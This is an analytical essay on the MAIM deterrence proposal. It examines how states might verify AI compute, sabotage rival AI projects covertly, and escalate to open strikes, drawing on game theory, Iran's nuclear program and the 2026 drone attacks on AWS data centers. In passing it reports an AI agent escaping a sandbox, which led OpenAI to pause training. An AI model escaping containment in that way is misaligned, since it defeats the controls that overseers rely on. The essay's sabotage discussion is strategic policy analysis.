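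Inspectors looking for a recursion need to know what chips are being used for as well as where they are. The 10,000 AI researchers in the proposal's illustration would be copies of a finished model running side by side, and a company answering customers' questions runs many copies of a model in the same way. Rules that allow a chip to run models but not train them would therefore permit much of a recursion, at least until the developer trained the next generation.

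| Question for inspectors | Proposed check | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Which country are the chips in? | Location reports from the chips | Smuggled chips may have no such feature, or somebody may have disabled it |
| Have declared chips moved? | Cameras that reveal tampering | Chips nobody declared |
| Has a model passed an agreed limit? | Shared tests, and auditors who read the training code and data | Hidden abilities, and later improvements |
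| Is a data center building a dangerous new model? | An AI inspector that reads code on site and reports only a verdict | Both governments have to trust the inspector |
| Has a state given up a dangerous model? | No settled method | Hidden copies |

The AI inspector, the most ambitious of these ideas, would examine a developer's code and commands and reveal little except whether the developer was following the rules. A human inspector could not do this as easily, because a person might remember or leak what they saw. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the method as speculative. Each government would also want assurance that the other had not tampered with the inspector, and that the code it read was the code the data center was running.

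Larsen and colleagues are fairly optimistic about testing the models themselves, and think a third party could easily assemble a shared set of texts for comparing companies' models. Checking for cheating would require much more access. Auditors might have to read the training algorithms and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had deliberately hidden. A rival government would be an unlikely choice of auditor, since it would learn how to build the model.

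Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025 that research since their original paper had given an "early yet promising" picture of how states could carry out such checks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a case that looks much harder to check. If existing AIs can already automate AI research, even a state with few chips might have a short breakout time, so rivals might want it to delete those systems and return to weaker ones. Verifying that it had done so "appears difficult". A copy of a deleted model may exist somewhere else, which makes deletion harder to verify than the destruction of missiles, which inspectors can count.

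### Judging the damage

After a covert attack, the saboteur has to find out whether the rival's project has stopped. Much of what makes the attack easy to hide also makes its result hard to see. For example, because training is unpredictable, the victim may mistake sabotage for bad luck, but the saboteur may also mistake bad luck for successful sabotage.

Stuxnet's makers had an unusual advantage in judging whether the sabotage worked, because international inspectors visited Natanz and regularly published how many centrifuges Iran was using. Even with those reports, analysts disagree about how long the attack delayed Iran. No comparable inspectors visit AI data centers to count failed training runs.

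Without such reports, a saboteur would have to rely partly on the rival's public actions, such as a late release or a canceled product, but companies have many reasons to delay. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. If a foreign government had secretly attacked one of those models in August, it might have taken the pause as proof that the attack had worked.

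In another made-up example, a saboteur thinks there is a 50% chance that its attack stopped the rival's project, and waits to see whether the rival releases a new model on schedule. If the attack worked, there is a 90% chance of no release and a 10% chance that the rival releases a model it finished earlier. If the attack failed, there is still a 40% chance of no release, because of ordinary delays or because the rival keeps its best model for internal use.

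If no model appears, the chance that the sabotage worked rises to 69%. A saboteur that took this as success and stopped would be wrong almost a third of the time, and the rival would carry on undisturbed. If a model does appear, the chance falls to 14%. A saboteur that then escalated would, about one time in seven, be attacking a project it had already stopped.

How the saboteur should respond to this evidence depends on the stakes. Suppose an open strike would certainly stop the project but cause the saboteur a loss of 100, and the project would certainly succeed if left alone. If the rival's success would cause the saboteur a loss of 200, it should escalate only when the chance that the project is still running is above 50%. With no new model in sight, that chance is 31%, so the saboteur holds back and risks stopping too early. If the rival's success would cause a loss of 10,000, the saboteur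 should escalate whenever the chance is above 1%. It would then strike openly on the same evidence, with a 69% chance that the strike was unnecessary. Since the proposal describes the stakes as national survival, needless escalation may be the more likely mistake.

Trying the milder methods first works only if the attacker can learn from the attempt whether they are enough. An attacker can probably tell from outside when an open cyberattack has shut down a data center, but covert sabotage gives it much less evidence of whether the attack worked.

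Spies inside the project could tell the saboteur much more. But a developer that noticed the damage would search for intruders and disloyal employees, and might remove the saboteur's sources while it repaired the model, in which case the saboteur could not see the project recover. The developer might also hide the recovery. Arnold notes that a state has good reason to appear less advanced than it is to avoid sabotage. A state that had just discovered an attack would have even more reason to pretend it had worked.

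A state that really has stopped its project wants the saboteur to know, so that the attacks end, but it cannot easily prove that it has no spare copy of the model and no second project elsewhere. Letting inspectors in might help, but they would also learn how much damage the attack had done and where the project remained vulnerable. If the sabotage is still secret, the state does not know that it has a saboteur to convince.

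## Why the hidden stage may be short

A state that relies on hidden sabotage needs time for it to work and needs the rival not to discover it. If time runs out or the rival discovers the sabotage, the state has to choose between using open force and letting the rival's project continue.

### How many attempts fit in the time available

Suppose each covert attempt takes two months, including the time to learn the result, and has a 30% chance of stopping the rival's project. If the project is six months from success, the saboteur has time for three attempts. The chance that all three fail, leaving the saboteur to decide whether to use open force, is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. If the project is only two months from success, the saboteur has time for one attempt, and the chance of facing that decision is 70%.

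These figures are generous to the saboteur. Its spies would need time to notice the danger, and its leaders would need time to decide. The developer would also learn from each attack it discovered, so later attempts might be less likely to work.

| Time until the rival succeeds | Chance that every attempt fails, if each has a 30% chance | The same, if detection and decision use up two months | The same, if each attempt is half as likely to work as the last |
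|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| 4 months | 49% | 70% | 60% |
| 6 months | 34% | 49% | 55% |
| 12 months | 12% | 17% | 51% |

Extra time helps the saboteur a great deal if its methods keep working, but hardly at all if they lose their effect. The saboteur also has to reserve some time for an open attack if it wants one as a fallback. If it has six months and reserves one for the attack, it has time for only two covert attempts, and the chance of needing the attack rises from 34% to 49%.

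On the other hand, an attack that fails to stop a project may still delay it. If each failed attempt delayed the developer by 20 days, as in the earlier training example, the saboteur with six months would have time for a fourth attempt. The chance that all four failed would drop to 24%.

The length of this period is disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to David Abecassis the view that a recursion might take only days to weeks. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis himself says more cautiously that some people find it plausible that a recursion would move too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. If a recursion did take only days to weeks, a state that waited for it to begin would have no time for a two-month covert attempt. The state could start earlier, but with weaker evidence that the project was dangerous.

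Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, but the outcome varies widely within that range. In the simplest version of the example, the chance of reaching the decision about open force is 70% with two months and 12% with twelve.

Delaney points out that a very fast takeoff might take China by surprise, while in a very slow one the United States might never gain a decisive advantage. China would be most likely to attack if the takeoff speed fell between these extremes. At the faster end of that range, it would see the danger in time to act, but perhaps not in time to act covertly.

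In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that there will be a deadline. He expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps" and at different speeds in different fields. Even brilliant AI would have to wait for people to validate its discoveries and manufacture its inventions. If he is right, hidden sabotage could continue for years without either side facing a decisive moment. But Mazarr adds that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and leaders who expect a sudden shift may act on that expectation even if they are wrong.

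### Methods that stop working

A government whose hidden attacks keep failing has reason to try something stronger. MIRI also argues that if sabotage can only delay a project, a state that wants to deter its rival has to threaten punishment as well, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Strategists often regard deterrence by denial as more stable and less escalatory than deterrence by punishment, so in MIRI's argument the weakness of covert sabotage is itself a cause of escalation.

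The rival can also make its project harder to attack, for instance by moving its data centers underground. A saboteur that sees construction begin has a reason to strike before it is finished.

The size of this incentive depends on how much delay would reduce an open strike's chance of success. If a strike had a 90% chance of stopping the project whether it came now or later, trying a covert attack first would raise the saboteur's overall chance slightly, to 93%. If the strike's chance would fall from 90% to 40% by the time the covert attempt was over, trying it first would lower the overall chance to 58%, which would give a careful saboteur a strong reason to skip the hidden stage.

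Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend the MAIM proposal, advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. This is a lot to ask of a government, as is leaving its networks open to cyberattack.

### Exposure

The six-month example so far assumes that the saboteur never gets caught. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, a 25% chance of exposure that ends the secret campaign, and a 45% chance of failing unnoticed, the saboteur succeeds in one of the three attempts 50% of the time. The victim exposes the campaign 41% of the time. In the remaining 9% of cases, the saboteur reaches the end of the six months without success or exposure, so the hidden stage ends in exposure much more often than it ends at the deadline.

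A state whose sabotage is exposed loses its main diplomatic reason to stay covert, because it already faces the consequences of having attacked. The rival will be searching its systems, so other hidden methods may stop working too. If the rival's project is still running, open force looks better by comparison than it did before.

Exposure also changes who is responsible for responding. Delaney expects the American government to take a more active role in AI if China attacks American projects. This might make negotiation easier, since Chinese officials would deal with a government instead of several companies. Intelligence agencies and the military might also step in to protect the data centers, which would make a covert attack even harder to repeat.

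Escalation is not automatic, because a saboteur that gets caught may stop, and the victim may prefer to keep the matter private. But in some circumstances, secrecy would have very little value from the start. Delaney notes that if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan, Chinese attacks on AI infrastructure inside the United States would seem less outlandish.

### Retaliation at a higher rung

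The victim may answer a limited attack with a much larger one, and an attacker who expects this may not act at all. Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest problem with MAIM's credibility. They argue that Chinese leaders who took the nuclear warning in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review seriously might prefer to risk American domination rather than attack.

A corrupted training run that hurts nobody seems unlikely to bring a nuclear response, so the objection is stronger against overt attacks. But Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely integrated into economic and military power, so an attack on it may look more escalatory than the attacker intended. An attacker who disables a data center to interrupt training may also disable a service that the victim's armed forces use.

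Threats of retaliation can lengthen or shorten the hidden stage. If the victim would retaliate lightly for hidden sabotage and heavily for a missile strike, the attacker has a reason to stick to hidden sabotage. That reason disappears if the victim would respond just as harshly to both.

An example shows the effect. An attacker would lose 150 if its rival succeeded and has time for only one attack. A hidden attack has a 30% chance of stopping the project and a 25% chance of exposure. An open strike has a 90% chance of stopping it, and everyone will know who was responsible. The attacker's average losses are then:

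| Retaliation the attacker expects | Doing nothing | Hidden attack | Open strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for a hidden attack, 100 for a strike | 150 | 107.5 | 115 |
| 100 for either | 150 | 130 | 115 |
| 200 for either | 150 | 155 | 215 |

The attacker's best choice is the hidden attack when retaliation is graded. It switches to the open strike under a uniform response of 100, because the attacker risks severe retaliation either way and the open strike is the method that works. The attacker does nothing only when the uniform response is 200.

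Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy similar to the bottom row of the table, in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation for any maiming attack. In a comment on their essay, a defender of the proposal called this "effective hardening" and thought it plausible but destabilizing. If the attacker sees only a 50% chance that the victim will inflict a threatened loss of 200, its expected loss from retaliation is 100, and it behaves as it does in the middle row. A half-believed threat of massive retaliation could therefore be destabilizing by leading to an open strike where a milder, graded threat would have led to a hidden attack.

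Delaney thinks that China would probably provoke American escalation if it sabotaged American AI projects while racing ahead with its own, but that the United States would be more willing to negotiate if China also slowed down. Slowing down is awkward for a state that fears domination, because it wants the delay in order to catch up.

### Fear of waiting too long

RAND published the best-known version of the escalation argument on March 13, 2025, eight days after Hendrycks announced the proposal. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that neither side would know when its rival's AI had reached the critical point. They predicted that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

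The phrase recalls the Cold War fear that one side would destroy the other's nuclear weapons before they could be used. The comparison is imperfect because a country that has lost its data centers can still attack its rival's.

The more serious danger is that the rival reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it. Mazarr argues that it could then prevent the attack. Nobody outside the project would know when they would lose the ability to sabotage it. A state worried about waiting too long would want to act early. Its rival, expecting this, would want to hide its progress and move faster, which would leave the first state with less information and less time.

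Negotiation could relieve some of the pressure, but the leading state would struggle to make a believable promise. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, explains that countries usually keep treaties partly because others would punish cheating by reducing trade or military cooperation. A country with a decisive advantage could ignore such penalties, and Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would be more than 50% likely to gain that advantage. The rival therefore has little reason to wait for a promise, unless the agreement also lets it check what the leader is doing.

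### Root's game between the United States and China

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, uses game theory to study these incentives more formally. It models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. In the first game, each country chooses only once. Both would have the most economic growth if they cooperated, but the equilibrium is for both to commit sabotage.

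This is the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. The payoffs below are illustrative and are not Root's:

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 3 for each | United States 0, China 4 |
| **The United States sabotages** | United States 4, China 0 | 1 for each |

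The United States gets a higher payoff by sabotaging, whether or not China does the same. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China sabotages. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" produced by an AGI breakthrough, and finds that each increases the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated play is a little surprising. In textbook versions of the game, repetition can make cooperation easier because a player that sabotages today can expect the other to retaliate tomorrow.

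Whether that works depends on *d*, the chance the players give to another round. If one act of sabotage ends cooperation for good, holding back is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total, while sabotaging now is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is at least as good whenever *d* is one third or more, which is easy to satisfy in an ordinary trade relationship.

Suppose a country that sabotages its rival without being sabotaged gains a wonder weapon, which raises its payoff from 4 to 100. Holding back then makes sense only if there is about a 98% chance of another round. Two governments that expect superintelligence to settle their rivalry within a few years would find it hard to be that confident.

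Root's last model gives more reason for hope. It includes dangers that accumulate as the race continues, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI, and AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. These dangers could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation. In the table above, holding back would become the better choice for both countries if each act of sabotage added a shared danger that took more than one point from each.

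In an equilibrium of mutual sabotage, both countries might settle into a routine of low-level attacks without going to war. The possibility of a preemptive strike makes this routine less secure. But the models only show what follows from particular payoffs, and real governments may value the outcomes differently or disagree internally about them.

### Beliefs that make an attack more likely

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. Burdette and Demelash (2025) study when leaders might want to make such an attack in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the working-paper version of RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They examine three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

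The danger depends heavily on what leaders believe. In issue 430 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark quotes the study as finding the risk highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last. Clark says the study also considers how well preventive methods would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway.

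This is a problem for MAIM, which depends on governments believing that superintelligence could give one state a strategic monopoly. Without that belief, they would have no reason to threaten sabotage, but it is very close to the beliefs that the study presents as most dangerous. Clark describes a similar dilemma for people who advise governments on AI. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, but withholding that information hardly seems wise either.

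Some analysts would try to correct policymakers' beliefs about the advantage of building AGI first. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the military gains from being first are easy to overstate, because even a perfect intelligence would face many of the obstacles that already make quick victories rare in wars between great powers. If policymakers agreed, they would have less reason to race or to work in secret. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also traces the danger to the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage.

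According to Mazarr, neither government seems to hold the alarming form of that expectation. American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. This is reassuring about the near term, but Mazarr acknowledges that a dramatic advance could change minds quickly.

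Burdette and Demelash also find that a preventive attack is relatively more likely when a state wants to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent a rival's. If they are right, an American attack on a Chinese project that was about to catch up would be a greater risk than the scenario most discussions of MAIM imagine, in which China attacks because the United States is pulling ahead. The hidden stage might last longer if the United States were the attacker, since it would have the better AI and perhaps better tools for covert cyberattacks.

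Serious sabotage could occur even if war is unlikely. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* suggests that China might attempt limited strikes or debilitating cyberattacks on American AI infrastructure without starting a full-scale nuclear war. Moving from hidden to open attacks would be a grave step, but the two countries might still be able to stop there.

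### What a ladder could change

Hendrycks and Khoja's general reply to critics is that the dangers come from the race, not from MAIM, and they apply this to the escalation argument too. They write that "escalation is unavoidable" if states are rational and have no cooperative measures. They present the escalation ladder, inspections, and talks about red lines as ways to replace "unstructured preemption" with something more predictable.

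The case for making escalation ladders known is most convincing where the danger comes from misunderstanding. A government that knows its rival's ladder is less likely to mistake a small cyberattack for the start of a war. A shared understanding of the ladder could also encourage governments to retaliate in proportion to an attack, which gives attackers a reason to keep their attacks limited.

The ladder does much less to ease the shortage of time. If a developer is two months from success, an agreed list of steps does not give its rival any longer to act. Both sides would know this, so the developer would have reason to doubt that its rival would start with the lowest step. Inspections could help more, because they might reveal a dangerous project earlier and leave time for several attempts at sabotage.

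Hendrycks and Khoja also accept that if a rival hardened its project and ignored intermediate escalations, other states could justifiably consider "sober next steps". A developer that read this would learn that surviving the early attacks might provoke worse ones, which could persuade it to stop its project or finish it sooner.

The proposal's effect on the overall danger depends partly on what governments would have believed without it. Intelligence agencies that already expect a decisive race will be preparing sabotage anyway, and clearer rules might restrain them. Governments that see AI as ordinary economic competition might become more fearful if their rivals began announcing when they would attack data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that security officials in both countries already understand the stakes. If so, the proposal is more likely to reduce the danger, but Mazarr's description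 of current thinking gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

### Too weak and too escalatory

Critics often say both that MAIM's threats are too weak to stop a determined rival and that they could start a war. Mazarr, for example, argues that the threat lacks credibility because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, but also that the doctrine would be "profoundly destabilizing". This raises the question of how a threat could cause a war if nobody believes it.

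Hidden sabotage may be too weak, and its failure may push the attacker toward open force that is too dangerous. There may be no step in between that is both strong enough to stop a project and mild enough for the victim to tolerate.

An open strike can tempt an attacker even when it is unlikely to work. Let *s* be the chance that it stops the project and, as before, *L* the attacker's loss if the rival succeeds and *K* its loss from striking. After hidden methods have failed, an attacker that weighs only expected losses will strike if *s* × *L* is greater than *K*. If *K* is 100 and *L* is 150, it needs more than a two-thirds chance of success. If *L* is 10,000, any chance above 1% is enough. A strike that the victim dismisses as militarily hopeless might therefore still appeal to a leader who believes national survival is at stake.

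If *L* is small, hidden sabotage can fail without leading to anything worse. The attacker gives up or keeps causing minor delays, much as the players did in the exercises MIRI describes. The complaint about weakness would then be correct and the complaint about escalation mostly wrong. The attacker would also seldom need to escalate if hidden methods worked well. In the six-month example, raising the chance of success per attempt from 30% to 60% would cut the chance that all three attempts fail from 34% to about 6%.

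Both complaints are therefore most likely to hold when covert methods are poor, time is short, and leaders expect a rival's success to be disastrous. If leaders used open force in half the cases where covert sabotage failed, the overall chance of open force would be 17% with six months available and 35% with two months.

A government's beliefs about the stakes can also change faster than its ability to carry out sabotage. Planning Stuxnet, for example, took several years. A government that regarded AI as ordinary competition until its rival began a recursion might suddenly want to stop the project by almost any means, but have no covert way prepared.

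## What past attacks and exercises show about escalation

Nobody has documented a government sabotaging a rival's AI project to keep it from reaching superintelligence, so evidence about the pace of escalation has to come from other conflicts and from exercises. Iran's nuclear program is the most useful case, because its opponents attacked it covertly for years before bombing it openly.

### Iran's nuclear program from Stuxnet to open war

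| Date | What happened | How visible the attack was |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2007 to 2010 | Stuxnet damages centrifuges at Natanz | Hidden until outsiders found the worm in 2010 |
| 2010 to 2012 | Attackers kill four scientists linked to the program | Visible but unclaimed |
| July 2015 | Iran accepts limits on enrichment and closer inspections in return for relief from sanctions | No attack |
| May 2018 | The United States leaves the agreement | No attack |
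| July 2020 | An explosion wrecks a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz | Visible but unclaimed |
| November 2020 | Attackers kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's best-known nuclear scientist | Visible but unclaimed |
| April 2021 | Sabotage cuts the power at Natanz | Visible but unclaimed |
| June 2025 | Israel attacks nuclear sites and scientists, and the United States then bombs three sites | Acknowledged |
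| February 2026 | The United States and Israel begin a broader campaign | Acknowledged |

Iran's opponents began open strikes on its nuclear sites more than 17 years after Stuxnet's apparent first use, much later than critics of MAIM would lead readers to expect. But the sabotage was well hidden for less than three of those years. After 2010 Iran knew it was under attack and usually blamed Israel or the United States. For the next 15 years its opponents relied mainly on visible attacks that nobody officially claimed.

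The 17 years also include a long period of diplomacy. Israeli leaders seriously considered bombing Iran around 2012, and the talks that led to the 2015 agreement gave them less reason to do so. Without the agreement, the covert stage might have been several years shorter.

It is hard to show that sabotage changed Iran's choices for the better. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015, but it had also been under heavy sanctions for years. Sabotage may have helped by giving the sanctions time to work and making an Israeli airstrike seem less urgent.

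After the United States left the nuclear agreement, Iran responded to sabotage by doing more of what its opponents feared. Within a week of Fakhrizadeh's killing, its parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20% and threatening to restrict inspectors' access. A few days after the blackout at Natanz in April 2021, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, which is technically a short step from the roughly 90% used in weapons. Sabotage was not the only cause, since Iran was also protesting American sanctions and trying to improve its bargaining position. Still, its threat to restrict inspectors raises doubts about the MAIM proposal's prediction that the threat of sabotage will lead to more transparency.

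The covert stage ended for several reasons. By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and Israel said Iran was close to building a bomb. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building one. Although international inspectors had been measuring Iran's uranium for years, Israel and the United States, close allies, still disagreed about how near Iran was to a bomb.

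The attacker's loss from an open strike, *K* in the earlier examples, had also fallen. Israel had damaged Iran's air defenses in October 2024, and its war in Lebanon had weakened Hezbollah, the armed group that Iran had counted on to retaliate. The move to open force therefore depended on an unusual opportunity as well as on the limits of sabotage.

The pace changed once open strikes began. The June 2025 fighting lasted 12 days, and the second campaign started about eight months later. This is only one case, but it suggests that the length of the covert stage is a poor predictor of how quickly a conflict will escalate afterward.

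### How a nuclear-armed rival differs

In September 2025, between the two campaigns, Hendrycks and Khoja published a comparison of MAIM to the "ongoing US preemption" of Iran's nuclear efforts. The Iranian case supports their claim that states will sabotage a project they regard as a grave threat, and that some will eventually bomb it. It is weaker evidence of what China and the United States would do to each other.

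Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, answered the 2025 strikes by firing missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. These attacks hurt its opponents but did not threaten their survival. China and the United States could destroy each other's cities, so fear of retaliation should make either of them much slower to move from sabotage to open force.

The stakes might be higher too. Raising both *K* and *L*, the loss if the rival succeeds, tenfold doesn't change the result of the earlier calculation of when to strike. A leader who thought a rival's superintelligence was ten times as dangerous as an Iranian bomb might accept ten times the risk. Most leaders would probably be more cautious than this about nuclear war, but we can't tell from the Iranian case how much more cautious.

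An older case is closer in some respects. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered covert action and airstrikes to keep China from testing its first nuclear weapon. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested a bomb the following month. The United States chose to accept this even though China was a large country that had no nuclear weapons before the test. But American officials did not believe that one bomb would give China dominance over the United States, whereas MAIM assumes that a rival's superintelligence might.

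The sabotage of Iran was also one-sided. Iran could not do comparable damage to Israel's nuclear weapons program, whereas China and the United States could each sabotage the other's AI projects. This might restrain both of them, or each might use the other's attacks to justify its own.

The Iranian case also differs in timing, because Iran's opponents had many years while Iran stayed short of a bomb, partly by choice. The comparable period for AI is probably the years before an intelligence recursion begins. If a recursion took six months, the United States and China might have a long covert stage beforehand but a very short one during the recursion, when it would matter most.

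### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in the first clear example of a military attack on large commercial data centers. According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), AWS said that drones hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates directly and that another drone landed near one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and interrupted the power supply, and in some places water from the fire suppression systems did further damage.

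AWS divides each of its regions into zones, which are groups of data centers built some distance apart so that one can take over if another fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes took two of the three zones in the UAE offline. Banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region, but the disruption did not spread around the world as some AWS software failures have.

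The buildings were much harder to restore than the services. In September, AWS said it could not recover data stored only in one of the UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Customers who kept copies elsewhere could move their work.

#### Why Iran attacked them

Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain facility because of its supposed support for enemy military and intelligence work. Jeremy Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) notes that the American military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude models for some intelligence tasks. It is less clear that any of this work ran in the Gulf. The law and policy journal Just Security, quoted in NDTV's *Why Iran's drone strikes on data centres signal a new war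 frontier*, says that cloud companies must keep American government and military data in the United States or on Defense Department bases unless they get special authorization, and that it did not know of any such authorization for the Gulf.

If Iran believed its own explanation, it may have attacked commercial sites because of military work done elsewhere. A state trying to stop a training run could make the same mistake. It can see a data center from the air, but a large AI company has many data centers and can move its work between them.

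Attacks on both sides' data centers continued through the spring. On March 11, a missile apparently fired by American or Israeli forces hit a data center of Iran's state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran, according to Millennium Post's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centres*. On March 31, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened facilities of 18 American technology companies, which they accused of supplying targeting data for assassinations. Two days later they claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai and to have "destroyed" Amazon's in Bahrain, but IntelliNews said in *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* that it could not verify either claim. They later claimed another attack on the Bahrain site, this time in retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. AWS's public status page did not confirm that attack, according to w.media's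 *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*.

#### Why these attacks were not the top of a ladder

Iran's March 1 strikes resemble the kinetic attacks on MAIM's escalation ladder, but Iran had not first tried and failed to corrupt an American model. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes the strikes as a response to Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the campaign that had begun in February. Iran was already under heavy bombardment, and its stated aim was to hurt a supplier of its enemy's military.

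So the strikes are poor evidence of how quickly a state would move from covert sabotage to missiles in peacetime. They also can't show how the United States would respond to a strike on a data center alone, because it was already attacking Iran for other reasons.

Past attacks are better evidence about damage than about escalation. A few drones put an AWS region out of action for more than six months, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centers are vulnerable. A similar attack on a developer's main training site could cause a delay as long as China's estimated six-month lag.

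But the delay depends on how much of the developer's computing power is at that site. Suppose a developer has six months of work left and loses a site with 20% of its chips. If it can use the remaining chips equally well, it finishes in seven and a half months. If the site had 80% of its chips, it needs 30 months. The developer also needs a copy of the model elsewhere. In the UAE, the customers who lost data permanently were those who had kept it in only one zone.

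#### What happened to the norm

Delaney argued that a missile strike on a civilian AI project would break sharply with accepted conduct. That is now less true in wartime. Iran attacked commercial data centers and acknowledged doing so, and its opponent apparently hit one as well. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, expects physical attacks on data centers to become more common as AI becomes more important.

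The peacetime norm has changed less. The strikes took place in a regional war, outside American territory, and Iran had few relations with the United States left to damage. A Chinese missile attack on a data center in Virginia during peacetime would still be shocking. The precedent might matter more in a crisis over Taiwan, where either government could cite the Gulf strikes to argue that data centers supporting a military are ordinary targets.

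Owners are also adapting. AWS has told customers to leave its damaged Middle Eastern regions, and the UAE is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that companies building in the region might need missile defense. Brookings is more doubtful about such protection, because reinforced buildings and air defenses are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by swarms of cheap drones.

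If such defenses spread to the largest AI sites, a missile strike will become less reliable as a last resort, and rivals may be tempted to strike before the defenses are finished. Iran's attacks may therefore unintentionally make MAIM less stable.

### How often cyberattacks lead to military force

Research on cyber conflict offers more support for the idea of a long covert stage. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness collected public reports of cyberattacks between governments with a history of hostility. Only 20 of the 126 pairs of rivals had used cyberattacks against each other. Those attacks were mostly limited, and Valeriano and Maness concluded that states were showing restraint.

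Iran's response to Stuxnet fits this pattern. American officials blamed Iran for attacks that disrupted the websites of American banks in 2012 and 2013, and for one that wiped tens of thousands of computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco in 2012. Neither Iran's response to Stuxnet nor the American response to the bank attacks included a military strike. In 2016 American prosecutors indicted seven Iranians for the bank attacks.

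Governments sometimes use cyberattacks to avoid using force. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off an airstrike at the last minute, and the American military attacked Iranian computer systems instead. The best-known case of a government answering a cyberattack with force came a month earlier, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza where it said Hamas hackers had been working. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging heavy fire that weekend, so the cyberattack did not start the violence.

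In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to an attack, varying whether the attacker had used a cyberattack, conventional weapons or nuclear weapons. People were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when they thought it had done about as much harm as the other kinds. This supports the MAIM ladder's distinction between cyberattacks and kinetic ones, since the method mattered to respondents as well as the damage.

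Ordinary citizens do not decide how to retaliate, but games with more experienced players have given similar results. Schneider's *Cyber and Crisis Escalation* (2017) reviews war games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016. The players were reluctant to answer cyberattacks with military force. They were also reluctant to launch cyberattacks before conventional fighting had begun, because they worried about escalating the crisis. The second finding is less helpful to MAIM, which needs governments to be willing to use cyberattacks early.

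Doubt about the attacker's identity slows the response further. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes tabletop games about cyber crises in which players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were unsure whether a government was responsible, most noticeably in the game about Russia. One player called the dilemma "hurry up and wait". This delay would help a saboteur that wanted to keep its campaign going, but not one trying to send a warning.

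#### What the record leaves out

Most past cyberattacks had much lower stakes than an attack on a project that might produce superintelligence. Attackers also choose their targets partly by guessing what the victim will tolerate. If governments have avoided the attacks most likely to start a war, the lack of wars so far does not show that such attacks would be safe.

A record of past attacks without retaliation also can't rule out a small risk of it. Suppose researchers had studied 200 cyberattacks and none had led to military retaliation. The true risk could still be as high as about 1.5% per attack, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no retaliation in 200 cases. A saboteur that carried out 20 such attacks would then face a 26% chance of at least one military response, which is a serious risk when the victim has nuclear weapons.

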